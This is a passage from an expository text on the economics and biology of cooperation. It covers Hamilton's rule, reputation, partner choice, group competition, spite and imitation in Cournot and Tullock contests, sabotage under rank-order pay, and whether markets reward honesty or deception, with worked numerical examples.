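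Hamilton (1964) worked out the theory behind this condition for relatives, so biologists call it Hamilton's rule. In his version, r is genetic relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for cousins. Selection therefore favours giving up 1 so that a sibling gains 3 (0.5 × 3 = 1.5), but not so that a cousin does (0.125 × 3 = 0.375). J. B. S. Haldane had joked that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins, the numbers at which his genetic loss and gain would be equal.

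Hamilton added an act's effects on relatives, weighted by relatedness, to its effects on the actor, and called the total inclusive fitness. Nowak shows that this method gives the same condition as Grafen's, although the exact genetics of sexual reproduction is more complicated than either. The argument also works without kinship. If people copy their neighbours' habits, for example, cooperators will tend to live near other cooperators.

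The condition is this simple partly because a defector in the donation game always saves c. In other prisoner's dilemmas, the gain from defecting can depend on what the other player does. Taylor and Nowak show that with assortment, cooperators and defectors can coexist if defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector. If defecting gains less against a cooperator, two outcomes can be stable, as in a stag hunt.

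### Reputation and networks

Nowak collected similar conditions for other ways in which help can reach cooperators. One of them is reputation. Suppose two players never meet twice, but each has a chance q of knowing the other's reputation. Cooperators help everyone except those they know to be defectors. Among cooperators, a cooperator earns b − c and a lone defector earns b(1 − q), so cooperation is stable if

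$$q > \frac{c}{b}.$$

In the running example, q must again be above one third for cooperation to be stable. The formula is the same as for tit-for-tat, with q in place of δ, because a defector now loses help from strangers who have heard about him instead of from the person he cheated. Defection is still stable too, because a lone cooperator among defectors loses by helping whenever she doesn't know whom she is dealing with. At q = 0.5, cooperators must make up more than half the population before they spread.

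This condition assumes that reputations are accurate, that they are either good or bad, and that everyone who knows a person's reputation agrees about it. Nowak wrote in 2006 that nobody had exactly analyzed the realistic case, where reputations come in degrees and people with different information disagree about them.

The condition for networks needs no knowledge of the other player at all. Everyone has k neighbours, and a cooperator pays c for each neighbour to receive b. Cooperators can do well by forming clusters. A lone cooperator has a better than neutral chance of taking over the population if

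$$\frac{b}{c} > k.$$

With b = 3 and c = 1, each person can have only two neighbours, as in a ring. The derivation assumes a large population in which payoffs affect fitness only slightly, and it also depends on who replaces whom. In Nowak's version, a random individual dies and its neighbours compete for the vacant place. These competitors are mostly two steps apart in the network, but they help those one step away, so they mostly avoid helping their rivals.

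Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues, who derived this condition in 2006, also tried a version of the model in which an individual reproduces first and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour. In this version, selection never favours cooperators, however large the benefit. The two versions have the same network and payoffs, and differ only in how individuals compete for places.

### Neighbours who compete for the same places

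Animals often live near relatives because they don't move far from where they were born. Hamilton suggested that this would help altruism evolve, but related neighbours may also compete for the same food or nesting sites. In *Altruism in viscous populations* (1992), the mathematician Peter Taylor worked out which effect is stronger in a simple case.

In his model, N females breed on each patch of land. Helping reduces a female's own offspring by c but adds a total of b offspring across the females on her patch, including herself. The mothers then die. Each offspring stays on its patch with probability s and otherwise moves to a distant one, and the offspring on each patch compete for its N breeding places.

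Let R be the helper's average relatedness to the offspring born on her patch, including her own. If reproduction is asexual, helping has three effects:

- The helper loses c offspring, each with relatedness 1.
- The patch gains b offspring, with average relatedness R.
- A share s of the b − c extra offspring stay and displace the same number of others. A share s of those others were also born on the patch, so this costs the helper s²(b − c)R.

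Helping spreads if −c + bR − s²(b − c)R is positive. Now, R depends on s as well. Two offspring born on a patch have the same mother with probability 1/N. Otherwise they are related only if both their mothers were born there, so

$$R = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}\,s^2R.$$

When Taylor substituted this into the condition, s disappeared and left b/N > c. Helping therefore spreads only if the helper's own share of the benefit is greater than the cost, which is the same condition as if her neighbours were strangers. With b = 3, c = 1 and four females per patch, the amounts are:

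| Offspring that stay | Relatedness R | Benefit weighted by relatedness | Loss from crowding | Net effect after paying 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.15 | −0.23 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 1.91 | 1.03 | −0.12 |

When 90% stay, the benefit to relatives is almost twice the cost, so anyone who overlooked the crowding would expect helping to spread. If b were 4, the net effect would be zero in every row.

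Taylor also found that helping can evolve if offspring help each other just before they disperse. With two mothers per patch and ten offspring each, a helper who gives up 1 to provide a total of 3 gets back only 0.15, but helping still spreads because many of those who benefit then leave to compete elsewhere. Later models upset the exact balance in other ways, such as by letting parents survive to breed again or leaving some places empty. In *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations*, Queller (1994) showed that Hamilton's rule still works if r measures how much more closely the helper is related to the recipient than to its local competitors.

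The same problem can arise between unrelated people who help each other in turn. Suppose each unit a partner earns sets a player back by a units, where a is 0 if the two aren't rivals and 1 if they are each other's only rivals. Cooperating with a tit-for-tat player is then worthwhile only if

$$\delta \ge \frac{c+ab}{b+ac}.$$

In the running example, the required chance of another round is 0.33 when a = 0 and 0.71 when a = 0.5. When a = 1, no game that might end can meet the requirement.

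West and colleagues (2006), in *Cooperation and the scale of competition in humans*, made this argument with an extended prisoner's dilemma and then tested it. Unrelated people played the game for cash prizes, competing either mainly with the people they were playing or more widely. As predicted, people were less likely to cooperate when competition was more local. West and colleagues concluded that people are most likely to cooperate when they interact repeatedly in small groups but compete for resources with many more people.

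In a newer experiment, reported in *Local competition promotes hurtful behaviour towards unknown others* (2026), people could hurt strangers as well as help them. They often hurt each other when they competed only within isolated groups. When competition extended across several groups, they hurt others mostly to punish free riders, who benefit from others' contributions without contributing themselves. They also rewarded those who helped, and they cooperated more.

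### The freedom to leave

In the models above, players don't choose their partners. When players can choose, one who wants a good partner has to be worth choosing. The biologists Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein called this a biological market in 1994, because supply and demand affect how much each side must offer. Cleaner fish, a well-known example, eat parasites off larger fish, their clients, but would rather eat the clients' protective mucus. Redouan Bshary found that cleaners serve clients that can easily visit another cleaner before those that can't.

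Generosity can then become a way to compete. In the running example, ten rounds of mutual cooperation are worth 20 to each partner. If giving away 1 raises someone's chance of being chosen as a partner by ten percentage points, it gains them 2 on average. The psychologist Pat Barclay calls this competitive helping. In an experiment he and Robb Willer published in 2007, people gave more when an observer would later choose one of them as a partner than when the observer could only watch. The observers tended to choose whoever had given more.

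Leaving a bad partner doesn't necessarily punish him, though. *Trust and Partner Selection in Social Networks* (Boero, Bravo and Squazzoni, 2010) points out that cheats in a large population can move from partner to partner. If a cheat can find a new cooperator every round, he earns 3 a round while steady cooperators earn 2. If he spends T rounds looking for each new victim, he averages 3/(1 + T) a round, which is less than 2 only if T is more than half a round.

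But if honest players also have to search for a long time, they may put up with being exploited. Suppose ten rounds remain and finding a new partner takes five. An honest player who leaves then gets five rounds of mutual cooperation, worth 10. Staying with a partner who helps only two times in three is also worth 10, so that partner can withhold a third of the help he owes without driving the honest player away. An honest player who could find a good partner immediately would have no reason to accept this.

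Partner choice therefore works best when cooperators find partners quickly and defectors find them slowly. Reputation can produce that difference, but only if it is hard to fake. If a defector has a chance f of passing for a cooperator, the chance of recognising him falls from q to q(1 − f). With q = 0.6 in the running example, cooperation stops being stable once f exceeds 44%. People can also be generous while others are choosing and stop once someone has chosen them.

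Boero and colleagues studied what partner choice does in a larger network. They had 108 Italian students play ten rounds of an investment game, with a new random partner each round. One player could send the other up to 10 units, which the experimenters tripled, and the receiver decided how much to return. Senders sent an average of 3.48 units and got back 2.79, so they lost money on average by trusting others.

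The researchers then simulated players with the habits they had estimated from the students. Arranging these players in fixed networks of different shapes made little difference compared with random networks. Cooperation increased substantially only when players could drop partners who cheated them, which isolated free riders and left cooperators with more connections. The students never had this option, so the simulation shows what partner choice would do if people's habits stayed the same. Barclay and Willer's results suggest that people would instead become more generous.

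### Competition between groups

Groups with more cooperators can outgrow other groups even though defectors do better than cooperators inside every group. Suppose there are two groups of ten, and everyone plays the donation game with random members of their own group:

| | Cooperator's average payoff | Defector's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nine cooperators and one defector | 1.67 | 3.00 |
| One cooperator and nine defectors | −1.00 | 0.33 |
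| Both groups together | 1.40 | 0.60 |

Defectors earn 1.33 more than cooperators within each group, but cooperators earn 0.80 more overall because most of them are in the group where people receive a lot of help. Calculating the cooperators' advantage from assortment gives the same result. A cooperator has an 80% chance of meeting a cooperator and a defector has a 20% chance, so r, the difference between these chances, is 0.6 and rb − c is 0.8. If the groups had eight and two cooperators instead, r would be 0.29 and defectors would earn more overall.

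This advantage doesn't last by itself, because cooperators become rarer within each group. Something has to keep the groups different. In the model Nowak uses, offspring join their parent's group. A group that reaches its maximum size n sometimes splits in two, and a random group then dies out so that there are never more than m groups. For a cooperator to succeed, its descendants have to take over its group, and that group's descendants then have to replace all the other groups.

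The odds of the first are below neutral by an amount proportional to (b − c) + cn. The odds of the second are above neutral by an amount proportional to (b − c)(m − 1). With b = 3, c = 1 and groups of ten, the first amount is 12. The second is 8 if there are five groups and 38 if there are twenty, so selection favours cooperation with twenty groups but not with five. When there are many groups, the condition is approximately

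$$\frac{b}{c} > 1 + \frac{n}{m}.$$

The model assumes that payoffs affect fitness only slightly and that groups rarely split. Migration also makes cooperation harder because it reduces the differences between groups. The average number of migrants a group receives over its lifetime adds directly to the right-hand side. With twenty groups of ten, cooperation in the running example fails if that number reaches 1.5.

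Human groups can differ in their customs even when people move between them, as long as newcomers adopt the local ones. Punishing free riders can help to maintain these differences. Punishing leaves the punisher worse off, but the loss becomes small once nearly everyone contributes and few people are left to punish.

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested in 2006 whether people would choose to live under such a system. In each of 30 rounds, 84 participants chose between two groups and then decided how much to contribute to a common fund. Members of only one group could also pay to punish or reward each other. At first, only about a third of participants chose that group. Its members contributed much more, however, and once the others saw that its members also earned more, most of them moved there. By the end, more than 90% had joined, and they contributed nearly everything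 they had. Contributions in the group without punishment collapsed.

Participants could move freely each round and see how members of both groups were doing. In real life, moving is usually harder and people know less about the alternatives. The experiment is also closer to competition for members than to Nowak's model, since neither group had to die out for the other to grow.

Groups can also compete directly. Puurtinen and Mappes (2009), in *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, had 192 students play a similar common-fund game without punishment. Competition between groups greatly increased contributions, even though the groups changed every round. It also raised average earnings, which punishment often fails to do because punishing is expensive.

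It isn't clear how much of this comes from rivalry itself. In the usual design, the group that contributes most wins the competition (Majolo and Romero, 2018). This gives each member a reason to contribute that would be missing in an isolated group. *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, the experiment Majolo and Romero were commenting on, found that people cooperated just as much when their group had to reach a fixed target and had no rival. In *Unity Through Rivalry*, Stringhi, Albertazzi and Gil-Gallen had pairs play a repeated prisoner's dilemma either alone or in a tournament against another pair. Pairs in the tournament cooperated more, even though winning earned them no money, and the difference grew with experience. So rivalry seems to have some effect of its own, although a shared target may often increase cooperation just as much.

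Firms compete as groups too, and a firm whose employees work well together may take business from others. Patrick Francois, Thomas Fujiwara and Tanguy van Ypersele reported evidence in 2018 that competition between firms increases people's trust in others. People whose firms faced more competition were more trusting. Trust also rose in US states where competition increased, among people who moved to more competitive industries, and among laboratory participants placed in competing groups.

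The comparison between firms is the weakest of these, since trusting people may choose to work in competitive firms. Following people as they change industries reduces this problem, and the laboratory experiment avoids it by assigning people to groups. But people who say that most others can be trusted aren't necessarily trustworthy themselves, and these results are about competition between firms. Coworkers who compete with each other for a bonus are in the same position as the local competitors in West and colleagues' study.

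### Hostility to outsiders

A group can overtake its rivals by damaging them as well as by producing more, so competition between groups may also select for hostility to outsiders. Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles argued this in 2007 using simulations of early human groups, in which neither altruism towards one's own group nor hostility towards others could easily evolve alone. The two could evolve together, because hostility led to wars and groups with more altruists willing to fight tended to win them. The anthropologist Robert Boyd raised a similar worry in *The evolution of the golden rule* (2004), saying that greater cooperation had only changed the scale on which people fight.

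Leaders can also provoke this response on purpose. West notes in *The evolutionary benefits of cooperation* that people cooperate more readily with others wearing the same colour T-shirt, and that emphasising a conflict with another group can make people cooperate within their own. His example is the enemy soldier on the Party's posters in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

The evidence that people who help their own group also tend to harm outsiders is mixed. Columbus and colleagues (2024), in *Personality correlates of out-group harm*, found that the two behaviors are associated with different personality traits. If people harm outsiders in order to benefit their own group, one might instead expect the most helpful members to be the most hostile. The simulations by Choi and Bowles show how both traits could have spread together in the past, but that doesn't require each person today to have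 both.

People can also be more hostile to members of their own group than to outsiders. In the experiments in *Local competition increases people's willingness to harm others* (Barker and Barclay, 2016), people competing locally were more willing to harm members of their own group than members of another, because their own group contained their rivals. *The nasty neighbour effect in humans* (Romano, Gross and De Dreu, 2024) reports a similar pattern in 51 nations. People invested more in contests against members of their own group than against outsiders or strangers, and this hostility appeared when they thought resources within the group were scarce.

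## What happens when success is measured against rivals?

When only rank counts, as with the bakeries competing for a prize, harming a rival is worth as much as helping oneself. Two players who care only about the difference between their payoffs have nothing to bargain over, because any change that helps one hurts the other. In the donation game, the difference is 0 whether both cooperate or both defect, so neither player has a reason to prefer mutual cooperation.

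Spite means accepting a loss in order to impose a larger loss on a rival. *An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite* (1979) discusses a possible example, in which an animal defends a larger territory than is best for it because this keeps others away from scarce resources.

### How selection can favour spite

In a very large population, a rare newcomer has almost no effect on the residents' average earnings, so it can spread only by earning more. In a small population, it can also spread by making the residents earn less. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy to finite populations. Under his definition, a strategy is stable if a lone newcomer never earns more than the residents. Players who use such a strategy behave as if each were maximising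 their own payoff minus the average payoff of the others.

Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, argued against Milton Friedman's claim that competition leaves only firms that behave as if they maximised profit. A firm that gives up profit becomes more likely to fail, but if it has enough market power to hurt its rivals more than itself, they become even more likely to fail.

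### Two sellers

Suppose two sellers of the same product each choose how much to produce, a setup economists call Cournot competition. Their margin, the price minus the cost of making a unit, is 12 minus their total output. In the table, the buyers' gain is how much more they would have been willing to pay than they did.

| | Output each | Margin | Profit each | Buyers' gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
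| Cartel | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 54 |
| Nash equilibrium | 4 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Perfect competition | 6 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 72 |

Suppose both sellers are at the Nash equilibrium, each selling 4 units, and one raises its output to 5. The margin on each unit falls from 4 to 3. That seller's profit drops from 16 to 15, but its rival's drops from 16 to 12, so the seller that expanded earns 1 less than before but 3 more than its rival.

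If sellers copy whoever earned more, the rival now moves to 5 as well, and both earn 10. If one seller then moves to 6, it earns 6 while the other earns 5, and once the other copies it, both earn nothing. The process stops there because a seller who went on to 7 would lose 7 while the rival lost 6, and one who cut back to 5 would earn 5 while the rival earned 6. Both sellers get the same margin on every unit, so the larger one earns more whenever the margin is positive.

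Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, proved that if identical sellers copy the most profitable one and occasionally make mistakes, in the long run they almost always produce the competitive output. They don't need to be spiteful or know anything about demand.

The two sellers lose 5 between them in the move from 4 to 5, but buyers gain 8.5, so the move isn't extractive when buyers are counted.

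### Why spite fades in larger populations

A seller can only hurt the sellers in its own market. Suppose many separate markets have two sellers each, and sellers copy whatever earns most in any market. With four sellers in all, one who moves from 4 to 5 earns 15, while the other three earn 12, 16 and 16, so the move still puts it ahead of their average of 14.7. With six sellers, the others average 15.2, and the seller who moves falls behind.

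Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, derived a condition for the stable output in this situation. For the two-seller example it gives:

| Sellers in all markets together | Stable output each | Profit each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| 10 | 4.15 | 15.3 |
| 100 | 4.01 | 15.9 |

Extra sellers make this difference only if they are in other markets. If all of them sell in the same market, the stable outcome is perfect competition however many there are. With ten sellers in one market, though, the Nash margin falls to 1.1, so spite removes less profit.

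Ireland also questioned whether anyone would copy a firm that had just gone bankrupt. Suppose each of the two sellers has a fixed cost of 10. If both produce 5, each earns 10 before that cost and breaks even. A seller that produced more would make a loss, though a smaller one than its rival's. So if firms copy only survivors, output stays at 5.

### Imitation in the laboratory

Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler tested these ideas in 1999 by varying what participants in experimental markets knew. Markets became more competitive when sellers could see each other's outputs and profits, and less competitive when sellers knew more about demand and costs. Some sellers imitated the most successful one, and others chose the best response to what their rivals had just done.

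Vega-Redondo's proof assumes identical sellers, and *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2010) showed that it fails if costs differ even slightly. Suppose both sellers produce 6 and one has a cost advantage of 0.01 a unit. If that seller cuts back to 5.9, it earns 0.65 and its rival earns 0.60. The rival then copies the cut, even though the other seller is ahead because of its lower cost. Output can therefore drift down as well as up, so in theory any output level the sellers share will occur some of the time. In Apesteguia and colleagues' experiment, however, the competitive outcome still predicted the results well.

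Experience may matter more than small differences in cost. Friedman, Huck and colleagues had participants play for 1,200 periods, far longer than usual, seeing only everyone's outputs and profits. Within about 50 periods the price fell close to cost, as would be expected if they were imitating one another. Later the participants learned to restrain output, which fell back towards the cartel level. Short experiments may therefore overstate how long people keep imitating when it costs them money.

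### Can anyone beat an imitator?

*Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) starts from an experiment in which people played a two-seller game against computer programs. On average, people easily beat every program except the one that copied whoever had earned more in the previous round.

To see why, suppose an opponent knows exactly how an imitator works and cares only about getting ahead. Both start at an output of 4. If the opponent jumps to 6, she earns 12 and the imitator earns 8, a lead of 4. The imitator then moves to 6 too, and the opponent can never add to her lead. If she goes to 5 first and then to 6, she leads by 3 and then by 1, for the same total of 4.

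Duersch and colleagues proved that in many games, including the donation game and every other symmetric game with two strategies, an opponent's total lead over an imitator can never exceed the largest lead possible in a single round. In the donation game, an opponent can exploit a cooperating imitator once, for a lead of 4, and after that the imitator defects too. The games in which an opponent's lead can grow without limit all contain something like rock-paper-scissors, where every move has another that beats it.

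Imitators are hard to beat, but two of them competing with each other can both end up with no profit. An imitator does well against a seller who always chooses the best response to the rival's last output. If the imitator produces 6, the best response is to produce 3. The margin is then 3 per unit, so the imitator earns 18 and the other seller earns 9. The imitator has no reason to copy a seller who earns less, and the other seller has no better response.

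Burkhard Schipper showed in 2009 that imitators out-earn best responders in the long run. He conjectured that imitation would take over if firms could also change their rule. In *Evolving Rules*, Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang (2025) found that imitation does not have to take over. Firms in their model compare the average profit each firm has earned since adopting its current rule, and they tend to switch to the rule with the best average. Suppose two imitators each produce 6 and earn nothing for nine rounds. In the tenth round, one switches to best responses and earns 9, while the other earns 18. The remaining imitator's average over the ten rounds is only 1.8, compared with 9 for the best responder, so it may well switch too. Both firms then settle at producing 4 and earn 16 each per round.

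If firms make fewer mistakes in choosing a rule than in choosing how much to produce, two outcomes survive in the long run. Either all firms imitate and produce the competitive output, or all choose best responses and produce the Nash output. If both kinds of mistake are equally common, imitators can also settle at other outputs, anywhere from 4 to 8 in the two-seller example.

### Contests in which nobody gains from the effort

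The same process can occur when no buyers benefit. Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended Vega-Redondo's result to a class of games that includes shared resources and lobbying. Suppose two fishing firms each decide how many boats to send out. The price of fish is fixed elsewhere, and each boat earns 12 minus the total number of boats, so the firms' profits are the same as those of the two sellers. If imitation takes the firms from 4 boats each to 6, they lose a combined profit of 32, which nobody else gains.

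In the standard lottery contest, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980, players spend money to win a prize, and each player's chance of winning is their share of the total spending. The prize could be a licence that several companies lobby for. With a prize of 100, a player who spends x against a rival who spends y expects

$$\frac{100x}{x+y} - x.$$

To maximise this, a player spends until one more unit adds 1 to the expected winnings, which happens when 100y/(x + y)² = 1. If both players do so, each spends 25 and expects a net gain of 25.

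If one player raises spending from 25 to 35, that player's expected payoff falls from 25 to 23.3, but the rival's falls further, from 25 to 16.7. For a player who cares about the difference between the two payoffs, the effect of extra spending on expected winnings counts twice, because it raises one player's winnings and lowers the other's by the same amount. The condition becomes 200y/(x + y)² = 1, and each player spends 50. Together they spend the whole value of the prize, so each expects to gain nothing.

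Burkhard Hehenkamp, Wolfgang Leininger and Alex Possajennikov worked out the general case in 2004. With n players and a prize V, each spends (n − 1)V/n² in the Nash equilibrium and V/n when the strategy is evolutionarily stable. For a prize of 100:

| Players | Nash spending each | Nash total | Evolutionarily stable spending each | Evolutionarily stable total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
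| 5 | 16 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The evolutionarily stable amount of spending is always n/(n − 1) times the Nash amount. Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger (2018), in *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation*, found the same ratio when players don't know how many others will take part. If players also decide whether to pay an entry fee, they are at least as likely to enter under evolutionary stability as in the Nash equilibrium, and they spend more once they enter.

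Total spending can exceed the prize when the chance of winning responds more sharply to effort. If each player's chance depends on their spending raised to the power r, both formulas are multiplied by r, provided that r is no more than n/(n − 1). With two players, r = 1.5 and a prize of 100, each player spends 75 in the evolutionarily stable case, for a total of 150.

Sano (2006), in *Does overdissipation prevail in the long run?*, considered it implausible that people would copy this habit, which leaves each player with an expected loss of 25. Under an imitation rule he thought more realistic, spending could settle at the value of the prize. Leininger (2019), in *Is it really Overdissipation?*, objected to calling the behaviour overspending at all, because ordinary payoff maximisers would do exactly the same if the losers had to pay for the winner's prize. With two players, the gap between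 winning 100 and paying 100 is 200, which is more than the 150 they spend between them. This is a reasonable description of a political fight over who taxes whom. It fits less well when the prize comes from outside, because the loser then loses only what they spent.

People in laboratory contests spend more than the Nash amount. In a 2013 survey of 30 such experiments, Roman Sheremeta put the median excess at 72%. Concern for relative payoff probably explains some of this, but it predicts an excess of 100% with two players and only 33% with four. People may also enjoy winning for its own sake. When Sheremeta later tested several explanations together, impulsiveness seemed to matter most.

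*Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest* (Milchtaich and Zahojay, 2023) showed that in Tullock contests mutual altruism can only help the players and mutual spite can only hurt them. If each of two players valued the other's payoff half as much as their own, they would spend 12.5 each instead of 25 and expect 37.5 each. But a player who did this against a self-interested rival would usually lose, so selection on relative payoff works against this altruism.

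### Rank-order pay and sabotage

Employers often set up contests among workers, for example by giving a bonus or promotion to whoever performs best. The economist Edward Lazear pointed out in 1989 that such contests reward workers for damaging each other's work as well as for doing their own work well.

Suppose two workers compete for a bonus of 100, and luck matters enough that each extra unit of lead raises the chance of winning by one percentage point. A unit of lead is then worth 1 to a worker, who can gain it either by producing one more unit or by destroying one of the rival's. Say that e units of effort cost e²/20 and s units of sabotage cost s²/10, so that sabotage is the more expensive of the two. Each worker then puts in 10 units of effort and destroys 5 units of the other's output. If a unit of output is worth 1, the results per worker are:

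| | Effort | Sabotage | Output left | Cost to the worker | Value created |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 100, sabotage impossible | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Bonus of 100, sabotage possible | 10 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| Bonus of 33, sabotage possible | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Both workers sabotage each other, so neither gains an advantage and each still wins half the time. With a bonus of 100, the contest destroys more value than it creates. The possibility of sabotage cuts the best bonus to a third of what it would otherwise be. Lazear concluded that firms may have good reason to keep pay fairly equal among people who can harm each other's work.

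Christine Harbring and Bernd Irlenbusch tested the main prediction in a laboratory experiment published in 2011. Both effort and sabotage rose with the gap between the winner's and the loser's pay. Participants sabotaged each other less when the instructions called it "sabotage", so their choices didn't depend only on the payoffs. However, they were only choosing numbers that stood for effort and harm.

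Jeffrey Carpenter, Peter Hans Matthews and John Schirm had people prepare letters and envelopes and let them report on each other's output. Some participants could also win a $25 bonus for being the most productive. The bonus increased effort only when the reports didn't affect pay. When they did, people competing for the bonus marked each other down more. They also worked less, apparently because they expected others to mark them down.

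Evidence from outside the laboratory includes Spanish football, where in 1995 the league raised the reward for a win from two points to three, while a draw still earned one. Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta found that teams then played more attackers but also committed more fouls, and did not score more goals. In a survey of Australian workplaces, Robert Drago and Gerald Garvey found that workers helped each other less where promotion incentives were stronger. That comparison is weaker because workplaces with strong promotion incentives may differ in other ways.

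Rank can lead people to sabotage rivals even when no money depends on it. Gary Charness, David Masclet and Marie Claire Villeval paid participants a flat wage and told some of them how they ranked. People worked harder when they knew their rank, but some also paid out of their own earnings to sabotage others or to inflate their own score, and performance dropped sharply once sabotage was possible.

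## Do markets reward honest dealing or deception?

Sellers need buyers to choose them, unlike workers competing for a bonus, who gain from each other's failures whatever anyone else thinks of them. A buyer who catches a seller cheating can go elsewhere and warn others, so the seller may lose years of sales for one dishonest gain. This is the basic argument that markets reward honesty. It resembles the repeated donation game, where a defector gains once and then loses his partner's help.

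### How much honesty has to pay

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the threat of losing customers is enough to keep sellers honest. They assumed that no court enforces promises, that managers care only about money, and that all buyers hear about any cheating before their next purchase.

Suppose a good product costs 10 to make, and a shoddy one that looks the same until someone uses it costs 6. At a price p, an honest seller earns p − 10 every period, which is worth (p − 10)/(1 − δ) in total. A cheat earns p − 6 once and never sells again. Honesty pays at least as well if

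$$\frac{p-10}{1-\delta} \ge p-6, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p-10 \ge \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\times 4,$$

where 4 is the saving from cheating. If δ = 0.8, the seller needs a margin of at least 1, and so a price of at least 11:

| Price | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 6 |
| 11 | 5 | 5 |
| 10.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 |

Competition that forces the price down to 10.5 removes sellers' financial reason to be honest. At 10, which only just covers the cost of good quality, every seller who cares only about money will cheat. Buyers who realise this won't pay for more than shoddy quality, so nobody makes the good product, even if buyers would have paid 11 for it.

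Klein and Leffler compare the extra margin to "protection money" that buyers pay for honest treatment. They credit the idea to Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths earned high wages partly because customers had to trust them with precious metals.

Newcomers cannot win customers by undercutting sellers who profit at a price of 11, because buyers who know what good quality costs would take a price of 10.5 as a sign of shoddy goods. Newcomers instead compete by spending money on things that would be worthless if they lost their customers, such as an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one particular shop. At a price of 11, they can spend up to 5 in this way for each unit they expect to sell per period. This spending uses up the profit and serves as collateral, because a seller who cheats loses what it spent. Lavish advertising that contains no facts about the product can therefore show buyers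 that the seller has something to lose by cheating.

This depends on buyers knowing roughly what honest production costs. If they just buy the cheapest product that claims to be good, nothing keeps the price at 11.

The necessary margin also depends on how soon a seller who cheats loses business. At an interest rate of 5% a year, the margin is 0.20 for something people buy every year and 2.52 for something they buy every ten years. If buyers have only a one-in-four chance of discovering the cheating in each period, the margin must be four times as large, which raises the price in the example from 11 to 14. No price is high enough to keep sellers honest if buyers never discover the cheating.

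Competition can make the problem worse by threatening a firm's survival. A firm likely to close soon has less to lose from a bad reputation. If δ falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the price needed to keep the firm honest rises from 11 to 12.67, while competition pushes the price down. And if everyone knows which period will be the firm's last, honesty unravels backwards from that period, as cooperation does in a repeated game with a known end.

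### When buyers cannot tell good from bad

The economist George Akerlof described a more extreme case in his 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", American slang for bad used cars. Buyers in his model cannot judge a car's quality before buying it, and sellers have no reputation to protect.

Suppose cars are worth anywhere from 0 to 2,000 to their owners, with every value equally common, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of 1,000, only people whose cars are worth less than 1,000 to them will sell. The average car on sale is then worth 500 to its owner and 750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1,000. At a price of 500, the average car on sale is worth only 375 to a buyer. The same thing happens at every price, so no cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

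In Akerlof's example, owners of good cars withdraw from the market even if nobody lies, because they can't prove their cars are good. He concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives away as well as the money buyers lose. He saw guarantees, brand names and professional licences as ways to reduce the problem.

Brand names matter because each seller needs its own reputation. If ten farmers sell milk under one label and buyers can't tell whose milk is whose, a farmer who waters down their milk keeps the whole saving but bears only about a tenth of the lost sales.

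### Hidden charges

Competition can also fail to protect buyers who could find out the full price but don't think to look. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) uses the example of a hotel room that costs Hilton 100 dollars to provide. Guests don't think about extras such as parking and telephone calls when they book, but end up spending 20 dollars on them. The extras cost Hilton nothing, so competition pushes the advertised price down to 80 dollars, and Hilton just breaks even.

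A rival called Transparent could charge 100, include the extras, and warn everyone about what Hilton charges for them. But a guest who hears the warning can book at Hilton for 80 and avoid the extras, for example by taking a taxi instead of parking a car. If she would pay 10 to avoid this trouble, staying at Hilton is equivalent to paying 90, which is still less than Transparent's 100. The warning helps guests and costs Hilton money, but it brings Transparent no business. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

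Now suppose a quarter of guests know about the extras from the start. Hilton then needs to charge 85 for the room to break even. Unaware guests pay 105. Aware guests pay 85 and go to trouble equivalent to another 10, for a total of 95. Compared with an honest price of 100, three of every four guests lose 5 each, or 15 in total, and the fourth gains 5. The practice is therefore extractive even though the hotel makes no profit from it.

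In this example, hiding the charge is more profitable than advertising it only if more than half of guests are unaware of it. A hotel that hides a charge of 20 collects it only from the unaware guests. If it instead advertised a charge of 10, all its guests would be willing to pay, since avoiding the extras would cost them just as much.

Gabaix and Laibson cite a finding that only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought their printer. People do learn, and bank customers pay less in hidden fees the longer they have been with a bank. But new customers keep arriving, people forget, and banks can introduce new fees.

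In their 2015 book *Phishing for Phools*, Akerlof and Robert Shiller argued more broadly that if people have a weakness someone could profit from, someone will exploit it. They compared this to supermarket queues, where it is hard to find a much shorter line because other shoppers have already looked for one. The same reasoning suggests that someone will sell protection against these tricks if doing so is profitable. Transparent can't profit from its warning because it earns money only by filling rooms, but a consumer magazine that readers pay for might profit from publishing one.

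### When the buyer gains from the misconduct

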